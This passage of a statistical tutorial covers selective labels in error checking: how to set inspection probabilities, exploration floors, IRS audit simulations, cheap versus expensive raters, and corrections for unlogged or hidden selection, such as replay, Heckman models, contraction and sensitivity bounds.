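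They prove that the extra loss, compared with a policy that knows every level's accuracy, grows at most about as fast as $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ confidence levels, and that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. On the medical questions, where the model's confidence was a poor guide, a policy that trusted the stated confidence had 20 to 65 times the extra loss of their best version. That version also outperformed the other methods compared in all six of their main tests.

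Their algorithm makes no random draws, so each of its selection probabilities is one or zero. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves more generally that if a randomized learner can learn a class of rules from this feedback, a deterministic learner can too, provided some rule in the class fits the data perfectly. But off-policy evaluation needs probabilities between zero and one, so a controller can learn a good checking policy and still leave a log that is nearly useless for evaluating a different one.

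## How should the controller set its selection probabilities?

In the running example, inspectors have time for about 1,400 checks. The table compares four ways the operator could divide them between risky and safe items, using the true error rates of 30% and 5%. The true overall error rate is 10%, and the last two columns describe its inverse-propensity-weighted estimate.

| Checking policy | $e$, risky | $e$, safe | Errors caught | Average estimate | Standard error (points) |
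|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky items only | 0.70 | 0 | 420 | 6% | 0.16 |
| The controller's | 0.50 | 0.05 | 320 | 10% | 0.91 |
| Best for estimation | 0.266 | 0.109 | 203 | 10% | 0.70 |
| Uniform | 0.14 | 0.14 | 140 | 10% | 0.78 |

Checking only risky items catches the most errors, but it makes the estimate four points too low because inspectors never see the safe-looking items. This is the only policy in the table that gives a wrong estimate, yet it has the smallest standard error, so an operator who judged the policies by their precision would choose it.

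Each percentage point added to the selection probability of safe items moves 80 checks away from risky items and lets 20 more errors through. Switching from the controller's policy to the best one for estimation therefore lets 117 more errors through. Switching from that policy to uniform checking lets through another 63 and makes the estimate less precise, so there is little reason to do it if the model's error rates are roughly right.

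Retraining the reliability model calls for another split of the checks. If the model learns one error rate for each group, its average squared error over all items is smallest with about 720 checks of risky items and 680 of safe ones, or selection probabilities of about 0.36 and 0.085. The split is nearly even because 700 checks measure a group's error rate about equally well whether the group has 2,000 items or 8,000.

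### The square-root rule

The best policy for estimation comes from a short calculation. Each error adds $(1-e)/e$, or $1/e - 1$, to the variance of the estimated number of errors. The controller doesn't know which items are wrong, so it has to use $p_i$, the probability that item $i$ is. It then minimizes $\sum p_i/e_i$ while keeping the expected number of checks, $\sum e_i$, equal to the budget $B$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the budget,

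$$\frac{\partial}{\partial e_i}\left(\sum_j \frac{p_j}{e_j} + \lambda\sum_j e_j\right) = -\frac{p_i}{e_i^2} + \lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_i = B\,\frac{\sqrt{p_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{p_j}}.$$

(If this gives an item a probability above one, the controller sets it to one and repeats the calculation for the rest.)

Risky items are six times as likely to be wrong as safe ones, so they should get $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4, times the selection probability. Under the square-root rule, one more check would reduce the variance by the same amount whether the item was risky or safe. The controller in the running example gives risky items ten times the probability, so one more check of a safe item would reduce the variance about 17 times as much as one more check of a risky item.

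Liu derives the same rule for YouTube, where violations are so rare that uniform sampling is impractical. Estimating a rate to within 20% of its value takes roughly 100 violations, which would mean reviewing 100,000 videos if one in 1,000 were a violation. Liu's team used a similar rule, which more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and narrowed the confidence interval by over 30%. A team that starts from uniform sampling can therefore catch more errors and estimate their rate more precisely, although beyond some point improving one worsens the other.

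The related rule applies when the operator also uses the model's predictions, or estimates each group's rate separately. The noise then comes from the residuals, so the best selection probability is proportional to the square root of the expected squared residual, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ if the predictions are right. In the running example, this changes the probabilities little, to 0.24 and 0.115. The difference is large for an item with a 90% chance of being wrong, which would get 4.2 times the probability of a safe item under the first rule but only 1.4 times under the second. A controller designed to catch errors would check that item before any other in the example.

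A simple compromise is to make the selection probability proportional to the predicted risk. *Entropy Regularization for Population Estimation* (Chugg, Henderson and colleagues) calls this model-proportional sampling. In the running example, this gives probabilities of 0.42 and 0.07. Inspectors catch 280 errors, twice as many as under uniform checking, and the standard error is the same, 0.78 points. The weighted error rate has the same variance under both policies whenever the predictions are right and no probability exceeds one.

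But the predictions may be wrong. Suppose the model predicts a 0.5% error rate for safe items when the true rate is 5%. The standard error then rises from 0.70 to 0.84 points under the square-root rule and from 0.78 to 1.91 under the proportional rule, because taking the square root reduces the effect of the mistake. Both rules fail if the estimated rate is zero. Liu warns that this may happen when a band of scores contains no past violations. The rule would then never sample from that band again, so even a rule meant for estimation can produce an abandoned group.

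### Exploration floors

An exploration floor prevents this. The controller's policy in the table amounts to checking risky items first with a floor of 5%. With a floor of 2%, the controller would check risky items with probability 0.62 and catch 380 errors, 40 fewer than with no floor. The estimate would be unbiased, but its standard error would be 1.41 points because each error found in a safe item would count as 50 errors.

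A low floor is much better for detecting that a group has a high error rate than for measuring that rate. In a group of 5,000 items, a 2% floor gives about 100 checks. If 10% of the items were wrong, the probability that those checks find no errors would be $0.9^{100}$, which is below 0.00003. If 1% were wrong, it would be 37%. In a group of 200 items, the same floor gives four checks, which would find no errors about two times in three if 10% of the items were wrong.

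The operator can therefore start from the smallest problem worth finding. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one error in a group of $N$ items with error rate $p$, the floor has to be about

$$e_{\min} = \frac{3}{Np}.$$

For 5,000 items and an error rate of 1%, that is 6%, or 300 checks.

Checks that find no errors are informative too. If 100 random checks among 5,000 items are all clean, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%, which still allows almost 150 errors. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) shows how random checks of the items a system passed over put an upper bound on the number of relevant items it missed. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) mixes a variance-minimizing allocation with sampling in proportion to the number of records left in each group, so that exploration never stops.

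Liu recommends setting a floor by selecting a share $\lambda$ of the checks uniformly at random and the rest according to the model, with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5. With 1,400 checks and $\lambda = 0.3$, every item has a selection probability of at least $0.3 \times 0.14 = 0.042$, so no check can count as more than 24 items. In a continuous stream, the controller also has to keep to its budget without knowing what will arrive. The algorithm in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) does this by rescaling its probabilities so that their recent average matches the target, while keeping each one at or above the minimum.

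The floor also affects how well a controller can meet a guarantee about missed errors. The spot-check probability $\gamma$ in the algorithm of Gibbs and colleagues is such a floor, and the algorithm adjusts its confidence threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of all errors goes unchecked. Each error found below the threshold lowers it by $\eta\alpha$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and each error found in a spot check raises it by $\eta(1-\gamma-\alpha)/\gamma$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, an error found in a spot check moves the threshold 170 times as far as one found below the threshold, mainly because its step is divided by $\gamma$.

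Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of unchecked errors differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{n},$$

where $n$ is the expected total number of errors. With 1,000 errors, the second term alone allows a deviation of two percentage points when $\gamma$ is 5%, and five points when it is 2%. The guarantee needs no assumptions about the data or the quality of the confidence scores, but it becomes weak when errors are rare.

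### Softmax and stratified sampling

A floor treats all safe-looking items alike. Softmax sampling instead lets the probability fall smoothly with the score. Chugg and colleagues wanted to maximize the expected reward, here the number of errors caught, minus a penalty for the variance of the estimate. With a fixed number of checks, the variance depends on the chance that each *pair* of items is selected together, which makes the problem intractable. They replaced the penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. For a single check, the solution is

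$$\pi(x) = \frac{e^{m(x)/\beta}}{\sum_z e^{m(z)/\beta}},$$

where $m$ is the model's prediction and $\beta$ is the size of the bonus. For a batch, they multiply by the number of checks and cap the result at one. A large $\beta$ gives nearly uniform probabilities, and a small one gives nearly greedy ones. In a variant, a large $\beta$ leads to model-proportional sampling instead.

With $\beta = 0.109$, softmax reproduces the controller's ten-to-one ratio between the selection probabilities of risky and safe items. But the ratio grows tenfold for every additional 25 points of predicted risk. An item with a predicted risk of 80% would get 1,000 times the probability of a safe item, before any cap. Because softmax can drive some probabilities close to zero, an operator who uses it should add a floor.

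Exact probabilities are also hard to obtain for a batch of fixed size. Chugg and colleagues use Pareto sampling, which assigns each item a random number adjusted for its target probability and takes the items with the smallest numbers. The actual probabilities only approximate the targets. In the earlier example of two items with targets of 0.8 and 0.2 and time for one check, Pareto sampling selects the first with probability 0.87. The approximation is much better in large batches, where their estimates were nearly unbiased.

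Stratified sampling is easier to get right. The operator divides items into bands by score, fixes the number of checks in each band and selects at random within it. Each item's selection probability is the number of checks in its band divided by the number of items in that band. This method ignores the ranking within each band, so inspectors catch fewer errors than they would with finer distinctions. Liu cites textbook advice that there is little to gain from more than five to ten bands. With wide bands, items are also less likely to change bands when engineers retrain the model, which makes results easier to combine across versions.

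### An experiment with tax audits

The most detailed test of these trade-offs uses tax returns. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to report. To recover money, it separately audits returns that look suspicious, but it does not use those results to estimate under-reporting or to train its risk model. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one set of audits could serve both purposes.

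Henderson and colleagues used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 and treated them as the whole population, so the audit result was known for every return. Each year, a simulated agency could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit. It learned the results a year later, so its choices in the first two years were random. After that, it predicted how much each audit would recover with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, using 500 items of information from the tax return. Once the results arrived, the agency also had to estimate the average amount it would recover per return if it audited every return. Henderson and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times, each with a different random seed and a different 80% of the data.

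Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, is a form of stratified sampling. It transforms the predictions with a curve whose steepness controls how strongly the agency favours risky returns. It then groups returns with similar values into bins, draws a bin with probability proportional to its average value, and picks a return at random from that bin. The agency can also set a minimum probability for each bin. Because every selection probability is known, the agency can use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

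They compared it with three other approaches. The greedy policy audits the returns with the highest predictions. The epsilon-greedy policy does the same but chooses a fraction of its audits at random. The optimistic policy adds a bonus where the trees disagree. All three estimate the population average from the model's predictions. A variant of epsilon-greedy, labelled "random part only" in the table, selects returns the same way but estimates the average from the random audits alone, much as the IRS does now.

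The table shows the money recovered over the whole period, the bias and spread of the estimates as percentages of the true average, and the share of audits that recovered less than $200. The total error is $\sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \text{spread}^2}$.

| Policy | Recovered | Bias | Spread | Total error | Under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6M | 16.4 | 8.8 | 18.6 | 36.5% |
| Optimistic | $42.4M | 15.3 | 9.4 | 18.0 | 38.6% |
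| Adaptive Bin Sampling, best reward | $41.5M | 0.4 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, second setting | $40.5M | 0.6 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, model estimate | $41.3M | 6.1 | 7.5 | 9.7 | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, random part only | $41.3M | 4.3 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 38.3% |
| All audits random | $12.7M | 1.5 | 14.7 | 14.8 | 53.1% |

Every policy except fully random auditing recovered a similar amount, with overlapping confidence intervals, so known selection probabilities cost little revenue. But they made the estimates noisy. The unbiased estimate from Adaptive Bin Sampling was typically off by about 31%, compared with about 19% for the greedy policy's biased estimate. The epsilon-greedy policy had the lowest typical error, about 10%, although only a tenth of its audits were random. Auditing 600 returns at random without a model gave a larger error.

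Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public bodies, partly for legal reasons. Federal agencies have to estimate their improper payments, and guidance from 2018 required the estimates to be "statistically valid", which Henderson and colleagues take to mean unbiased. (Later guidance gives agencies more discretion.) They also object that the model-based estimates come with no guarantee. The greedy estimate was 16% off in the experiment, where the true value was known. A real agency would have no true value to compare against, so it could miss such an error in an estimate that looked stable and precise.

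There is also a statistical argument for their position, because random errors average out over the years but a constant bias doesn't. If the figures in the table describe a single year's estimate, and errors in different years are independent, then a four-year average would be more accurate with Adaptive Bin Sampling than with the greedy policy. The average would have to cover about 25 years to be more accurate than epsilon-greedy's. An operator who needs a usable figure this quarter and has no legal duty to avoid bias could reasonably choose the model's estimate with some random checks.

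The measured bias of 0.4% makes the method look a little too good. With a spread of 31 and only 20 runs, the average could easily have been off by seven points through chance, so the reason to believe the method is unbiased is the proof rather than this number. Chance could also account for the 4.3% bias of the version that used only the random part, which is also unbiased in theory. The greedy policy's bias is far too large to be due to chance.

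Doubly robust estimation might largely avoid this tradeoff between bias and noise. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that Adaptive Bin Sampling doesn't reuse information from earlier years in its estimates, and suggest a model could help. Chugg and colleagues later included the doubly robust estimator in their analysis of the same problem.

The experiment also shows that random selection alone isn't enough. If the results will be weighted later, the controller should use a rule whose selection probabilities it can calculate. On a second dataset, from a census survey, Henderson and colleagues tried Thompson sampling, which randomly draws a plausible value for each item and selects the item with the highest value. There is no simple formula for its selection probabilities, so they estimated them by simulating each step 1,000 times. About 75% of the estimates were zero.

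### When a cheap rating is worth buying

So far the budget has covered only checks, but predictions can cost money too, for example when a language model has to grade each item. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, ask how many items to rate cheaply for each one that gets an expensive rating. Let $V$ be the variance of the expensive rating, $M$ the mean squared error of the cheap one, and $c$ the cost of a cheap rating as a fraction of an expensive one. If every item has the same chance of an expensive rating, the best rate is

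$$e = \sqrt{c\,\frac{M}{V-M}},$$

provided $M < V/(1+c)$. If the cheap rating is less accurate than that, it isn't worth buying, and the operator should spend the whole budget on expensive ratings.

A model that is good at directing inspectors may be of little use for estimating the error rate. In the running example, the variance of the outcome is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, and the mean squared error is 0.08 even when the predictions of 30% and 5% are correct. If a prediction costs a hundredth of a check, the best rate is 28%, and the operator saves only about 5% of the budget compared with using checks alone. A grader with a mean squared error of 0.02 would lower the best rate to about 5% and save 69%.

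When the rate can vary between items, the best probability is again proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, and the most uncertain items always get an expensive rating. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both rules on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models' answers. They estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1, using a small fine-tuned model as the cheap rater and repeated judgements from a larger model as the expensive one. To reach a typical error of 0.05, the varying rate needed about 40% of the budget required with expensive ratings alone.

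That result relied on settings learned from comparisons between other models. When the method instead learned them from 200 initial labels, the improvement was smaller. On some datasets the varying rate was barely better than the best fixed rate, because the cheap rater's stated uncertainty predicted its errors poorly. The fixed rate always gave a substantial improvement, so it is a sensible default for a new system with no record of where its predictions fail.

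The calculation also assumes that the operator can always obtain more items to score. If the operator has already scored all 10,000 available items, leaving some scores unused has no benefit, and the checking rate depends only on how many inspections the operator can carry out.

### Objections to checking items that look safe

Random checks can take inspectors' time away from riskier items. Even the 2% floor lets 40 more errors through. If those errors could seriously harm someone, it is hard to justify skipping a risky item to check a safe one. This is less of a problem once inspectors can check every risky item, because only safe items are left to check. Until then, the operator should choose the floor by deciding which unknown problems would be worse than the errors it lets through.

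When the items are people's tax returns, a random check also burdens someone who has probably done nothing wrong. In the tax experiment, more than half of the random audits recovered less than $200, compared with 36.5% of the greedy ones. Henderson and colleagues cite critics who consider random audits unfair, and research suggesting that they can affect later compliance. These are reasons to keep the floor as low as its purpose allows and to use all the audits in the estimate. Adaptive Bin Sampling, which uses them all, recovered about as much money as the version that relied on a separate random portion of the audits, and its estimates varied less.

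Bastani and colleagues showed that a greedy controller can explore enough by accident when its inputs are varied. In the tax data, the greedy policy recovered the most money, but its estimate was still biased. Henderson and colleagues suggest that errors in the model and changes in the returns from year to year led it to audit many returns that a random sample would also have included. They caution that this may not hold in a larger population.

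A bonus for uncertainty can't simply replace random checks either. The optimistic policy audited people with high incomes more often than the greedy policy did, without recovering more money. The model's errors were larger for high incomes, partly because the amounts there vary so much, and the bonus couldn't separate that variation from a lack of data. A controller with such a bonus may keep checking inherently unpredictable items while neglecting those for which it has little data.

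Finally, items that look safe may become less safe if people can learn which ones the controller leaves unchecked. Liu notes that people who break YouTube's rules might upload more videos that are hard for its classifiers to detect, which would raise the violation rate among low-scoring videos. Henderson and colleagues make a similar point about taxpayers who know that nobody will audit them, although their paper does not model deterrence and describes the evidence on it as mixed. A floor is useful even if it catches few of these cases, because a few errors among the random checks would show that the old scores no longer predict errors as well as they did.

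## What can be done if the probabilities were never recorded?

If a log records which items inspectors checked but not the probability of each check, the operator can sometimes recover the probabilities exactly. Otherwise, they have to make assumptions about how the controller chose items, accept a range instead of a single estimate, or collect new data.

### Replaying the old policy

Recomputing the probabilities requires the fewest assumptions. Engineers need the version of the reliability model that was live at the time, the code that turned its predictions into probabilities, and the inputs as they were then. *Reject Inference and Sample Selection*, a textbook chapter on lending, similarly explains that a lender that can observe its own decision engine can weight by exact probabilities without assuming a particular form for the outcome model.

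Engineers should replay each decision separately, starting from the model in use that day. If they reran the whole period with new random draws, the controller would select different items and train different models, so the resulting probabilities would not apply to the checks that were actually made. Some procedures, such as Thompson sampling, have no formula for their selection probabilities, so engineers have to simulate each day's selection many times. With 10,000 simulations, the estimate for an item with a true probability of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.002.

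A replay can miss an input without anyone noticing. If the replay in the earlier example left out the code checker's warnings, it would give every safe-looking item a probability of 0.05, and the expected number of checks would still be right. But if the system generated its random draws from item identifiers, as Microsoft's did, engineers can regenerate the draws too, and a correct replay will select exactly the same items as the original controller. The replay without the warnings would reproduce only 112 of the 400 checks of safe-looking items.

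### Estimating the probabilities from stored features

If the old model or its inputs are gone, engineers can fit a new model that uses the stored features to predict which items the controller selected. They can then use its predictions as the selection probabilities. This requires stored features for both checked and unchecked items.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness when only some outcomes are visible. Without assumptions about how cases were selected, the data give only a range of possible trade-offs. If selection on observables and positivity hold, the two conditions described earlier, weighting by estimated probabilities gives a single answer.

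Under those conditions, estimated probabilities can even be slightly better than logged ones. In the running example, an engineer could estimate the probability for each group by dividing the number of checks by the number of items. This corrects for any chance surplus or shortage of checks and lowers the standard error of the estimated error rate from 0.91 percentage points to about 0.87.

The method fails under hidden selection, where the choice of items depended on information that is linked to errors but missing from the record. An operator usually can't measure how badly it fails. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, studied a case where they could measure the failure.

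Faithfulness tests measure whether a language model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, reflects the computation that produced its answer. In one kind of test, researchers change a value in the middle of a problem and see whether the model's answer changes as it should. Some published analyses include only the problems the model originally answered correctly. Correctness then has the same effect as a check, because it determines which results enter the average.

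Pan and Pan used arithmetic problems for which a program could compute the right answer after each change, so they had a result for every problem. The model GLM-5.3 responded correctly to the change in 50.7% of all 1,000 problems, but in 58.1% of the 515 it had originally answered correctly. The 7.4-point gap follows the covariance formula given earlier, with whether the original answer was correct in place of whether the item was checked.

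Estimated weights removed part of the gap. The weights used each problem's chance of a correct original answer, predicted from the number of operations in it that could be changed. Predicting that chance with a logistic curve lowered the estimate to 56.4%, which removed 23% of the gap. Using a separate rate for each number of operations lowered it to 55.5%, which removed 34%.

Most of the gap remained because selection also affected the results among problems with the same number of operations. With eight operations, for example, the model responded correctly to the change in 41.5% of all problems and in 50% of those it had originally answered correctly. Weights that depend only on the number of operations can't change that difference. The problem wasn't visible in the weights, since the largest was only 3.83 and the effective sample size was 472 out of 515.

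This was a hard test for weighting, with a single feature and one type of problem. More features might have removed more of the gap. Pan and Pan also tested three other models that made mistakes. All three had smaller gaps, and two of those gaps could have been due to chance.

### Modelling selection and outcomes together

In 1979, the economist James Heckman published a method that allows for hidden selection by modelling it. Suppose the outcome is the cost of an item's errors, $C$, in dollars. The method uses two equations:

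$$\text{the controller selects the item if } \gamma Z + v > 0, \qquad C = \beta X + u.$$

Here $X$ contains the recorded features that affect cost, and $Z$ contains the recorded features that affect selection. The terms $v$ and $u$ stand for everything unrecorded. Heckman assumed that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. If $v$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $u$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average cost among checked items is

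$$E[C \mid X, Z, A=1] = \beta X + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(\gamma Z), \qquad \lambda(a) = \frac{\phi(a)}{\Phi(a)},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$.

The last term is the selection bias. If $\rho\sigma$ is $10, the bias adds about $8 to the average cost of checked items that had a 50% chance of selection, and about $21 for those that had a 5% chance. An item whose recorded features made a check unlikely was checked only because some unrecorded factor strongly favoured it. If that factor is also associated with costly errors, such items will be unusually costly.

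The analyst first fits the selection equation to all items, then calculates $\lambda$ for each checked item and includes it as an extra variable when fitting the cost equation. The coefficient on $\lambda$ estimates $\rho\sigma$, and $\beta X$ gives the corrected average. When the outcome is either right or wrong, the analyst can replace cost with an unobserved score, where a score above zero means the item is wrong, and fit the two equations together.

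The formula that turns a selection probability into a correction comes from the normal distribution, and the data can't confirm it for unchecked items. The method also usually needs an exclusion restriction, a variable in $Z$ that affects selection but has no effect on the outcome except through $X$. The number of inspectors on duty might qualify. If similar items cost less on average when inspectors check more of them, hidden selection seems to favour costly items, and the size of the change helps estimate $\rho\sigma$. But the restriction fails if questions are also harder on the busiest days.

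Without such a variable, the correction depends on the curvature of $\lambda$, which is nearly straight over much of its range. For example, between selection probabilities of 2.3% and 50%, a straight line through the two ends gives 1.59 at the midpoint, where $\lambda$ is 1.53. The model would have to use differences this small to separate selection bias from the ordinary effect of the features. *Reject Inference and Sample Selection* attributes to Hand and Henley (1997) a proof that data on accepted applicants alone can't settle the matter, and warns that predictions for rejected applicants may look plausible while being arbitrarily wrong.

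### Using inspectors or periods with different checking rates

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues' *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) introduces contraction, a method that uses differences between decision-makers and doesn't require a normal distribution. It compares a predictive model with human decision-makers, even when people act on unrecorded information. In the bail example, the method requires judges who receive similar cases at random but differ in leniency. The most lenient judge releases the most defendants, so that judge's cases provide the most outcomes. The analyst uses the model to rank those released defendants by risk, then removes the riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. Outcomes are available for everyone who remains, so the analyst can directly compare the model's failure rate with the stricter judge's.

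In checking, the most thorough inspector corresponds to the lenient judge. Suppose two inspectors each receive 1,000 items at random and choose which to check. The first checks 600, and the second checks 200 and finds 50 errors. From the first inspector's 600 checked items, the model picks the 200 it rates riskiest, and these contain 65 errors. A policy that skips whatever the first inspector would skip and checks the model's top 200 among the rest would therefore find more errors than the second inspector with the same number of checks.

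The result doesn't cover a policy that also picks from the 400 items the thorough inspector skipped, because their outcomes are unknown. Contraction also can't evaluate any policy that checks more than 60% of items.

The same differences narrow the range for the overall error rate. Suppose the thorough inspector checks 600 of 1,000 items and finds 90 errors. The error rate among the 1,000 items is then between 9%, if every unchecked item is correct, and 49%, if every unchecked item is wrong. The second inspector's checks allow anything from 5% to 85%, but because items were assigned at random, the narrower range applies to those items too, apart from sampling error. A month with extra staff could take the place of a thorough inspector if the mix of items stayed the same.

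### Setting bounds

An operator who assumes nothing about selection can still bound the error rate by supposing that the unchecked items are all right or all wrong. The running example has 320 known errors and 8,600 unchecked items. If none of the unchecked items is wrong, the error rate is 3.2%, and if all of them are, it is 89.2%. The width of this range is the share of items that nobody checked, so collecting more data in the same way doesn't narrow it.

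A limit on hidden selection does. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, uses such a limit to bound a model's average loss on its worst cases, and it works equally well for an error rate. The odds of an error are the probability that an item is wrong divided by the probability that it is right. The analyst chooses a number $\Gamma$ and assumes that, among items with the same features, the odds for unchecked items are at most $\Gamma$ times and at least $1/\Gamma$ times the odds for checked ones. If a share $p$ of the checked items is wrong, the share of unchecked items that are wrong lies between

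$$\frac{p}{p+\Gamma(1-p)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\Gamma p}{1-p+\Gamma p}.$$

With $\Gamma = 2$, the error rate among unchecked risky items is between 17.6% and 46.2%, and among unchecked safe items it is between 2.6% and 9.5%. Adding the 320 known errors gives the range for the whole system:

| Limit on hidden selection | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None allowed, $\Gamma = 1$ | 10% | 10% |
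| $\Gamma = 2$ | 6.9% | 15.1% |
| $\Gamma = 3$ | 5.8% | 19.2% |
| $\Gamma = 5$ | 4.8% | 25.9% |
| No limit | 3.2% | 89.2% |

These figures leave out sampling error, which widens every range. In Mansouri's simulations with $\Gamma = 2$, raising the sample size from 1,000 to 100,000 reduced the average interval width from 0.61 to 0.15, on a scale where losses run from 0 to 1. With unlimited data, the width would still have been about 0.095.

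$\Gamma$ is hard to choose because the checked items can't show how different the unchecked ones are. In the example with the code checker's warnings, the odds for checked safe-looking items were about nine times those for unchecked ones. Assuming $\Gamma = 2$ there would give a range of 17.5% to 40.6% for the whole system, which excludes the true rate of 10%.

Mansouri used loans with known repayment outcomes to test the effect of this choice, hiding more than half of the outcomes in 20 different ways, always with selection strong enough to require $\Gamma = 3$. At every tested $\Gamma$ below 2, none of the estimated ranges contained the true loss. At $\Gamma = 3$, the ranges contained it in 11 to 14 of the 20 cases, depending on the model and how the worst cases were defined. With an allowance for estimation error, they contained it in 19 or 20.

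The limit also affected how the method ranked the models. With $\Gamma = 1$, it ranked one model above the other in all 120 comparisons and got 16 of them wrong. With $\Gamma = 3$ and losses averaged over the worst 5% of cases, it ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly and left the other 23 undecided.

Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, object that analysts choose such limits ad hoc and may make the bounds too loose to be useful. When the analyst has individual population data on only some of the causes of selection, their method weights by those causes and assumes the worst about the others. This avoids choosing $\Gamma$, but the selected sample has to contain the other causes, and the analyst needs their population averages and variances. An operator might have such data if inspectors noted whether each item they checked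 had a warning, and a separate report gave the total number of warnings. The bound can't account for a cause that appears in neither place.

### When the rule never checks some items

Weighting can't help if a deterministic rule chose the items, such as checking every item above a cut-off. Engineers may know every selection probability exactly, but it is zero for each skipped item. If the controller checked all 2,000 risky items and no safe ones, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 86%. A limit on $\Gamma$ wouldn't help either, because there would be no error rate among checked safe items to compare with.

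Estimated probabilities can hide the fact that some items had no chance of being checked. A logistic model fitted to the old scores may give those items a small positive probability, because its curve changes smoothly where the real rule jumped. The software then produces finite weights, as if those items could have been checked.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for selection bias often fail when past decisions determine which outcomes are observed, even if all the relevant factors are recorded. It proposes using consistent expert decisions to fill in some of the missing outcomes. For checking, this would mean treating an item as right if experienced inspectors always pass that kind of item unchecked. If the inspectors share a blind spot, however, this would label some wrong items as right, and that possibility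 may be why the operator is investigating.

Mansouri's loan data contain a large gap of this kind. Of 390,644 applications to LendingClub in 2012, 180,903 had recorded credit scores below the lender's minimum of 660, and none of those led to a loan. To estimate losses for all applicants, Mansouri had to extrapolate a regression fitted to issued loans to these applications. Of three models, the one that looked best on issued loans had the highest estimated loss on the worst 5% of applicants. This reversal is a good reason to distrust the ranking on issued loans, but the new ranking depends on an extrapolation that can't be tested with these data.

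Items just above the cut-off are probably much like those just below it, so the error rate among checked items just above it indicates what inspectors would find if the cut-off were lowered slightly. If the cut-off has changed over time, checks made under the lower setting can also be used to estimate the error rate between the two settings, provided the items themselves haven't changed. Neither method helps with items far below every cut-off the operator has used.

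### Checking a fresh random sample

If the old items still exist, the operator can avoid these assumptions by checking a random sample of them. A sample of 400 from all 10,000 items would estimate a 10% error rate to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence. About 56 of the 400 would already have results, so inspectors would need only about 344 new checks.

Drawing all 400 from the 8,600 unchecked items is more efficient. The operator multiplies the error rate in the sample by 8,600 and adds the 320 known errors. In the running example, this gives a margin of about 2.2 points. The calculation doesn't use the old selection probabilities, so it works after hidden selection or a hard cut-off. The operator can also compare checked and unchecked items with the same features to estimate directly how strong hidden selection was.

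Mansouri suggests next checking the items that would narrow the bounds most for the cost. In the loan test, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of one measure of the remaining uncertainty, compared with 16% when outcomes were chosen at random. For the error rate in the running example with $\Gamma = 2$, the rule would start with risky items, because each widens the range about four times as much as a safe one.

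But a range narrowed this way is right only if $\Gamma$ is large enough for the items that remain. Mansouri acknowledges that random audits can reveal more than the method assumes. When little is known about how the old choices were made, the 400 available checks are better used on the random sample.

Old items may no longer be available, or inspectors may no longer be able to tell whether those items were wrong. In that case, a random sample of new items measures only the current error rate, which may differ from the old one. The operator would still need one of the other methods to estimate the old rate.

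### Selection after the controller has decided

Even a complete log of the controller's probabilities doesn't account for items that drop out after selection. *Reject Inference and Sample Selection* gives a lending example in which 10,000 people inquire, the lender approves 3,400 and 3,000 take the loan. Only 2,900 have an outcome, partly because some borrowers repay early or refinance. The lender's approval probabilities don't explain why 500 of the approved people have no outcome, and the chapter recommends a separate correction for each stage.

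Skipped reviews have the same effect. In the earlier case, inspectors completed only 300 of 400 checks of safe items. Each check represented 20 items, so the 100 unfinished checks leave 2,000 items unresolved. Unless the operator can assume that completion is unrelated to errors, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 9% to 29%.

Pan and Pan had a small version of this problem, with missing or unreadable answers in 87 of 1,600 cases across four models. They counted these as failures in their main analysis, then repeated it without them. The selection gap shrank for all four models but remained above zero.

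A later decision can prevent anyone from learning the outcome. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 cardiac arrest patients. For 1,429 of them, nobody could learn whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, usually because doctors withdrew life support or the patient died of another condition first. Shen and colleagues considered weighting hard to justify because these decisions may have depended on unrecorded observations at the bedside. Instead, they collected estimates from three to five experts for each of these patients and treated the estimates as opinions, not true outcomes. Models that were about equally good at ranking the patients with known outcomes could give very different probabilities for the others. Moving their own model closer to the experts'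 estimates generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes.

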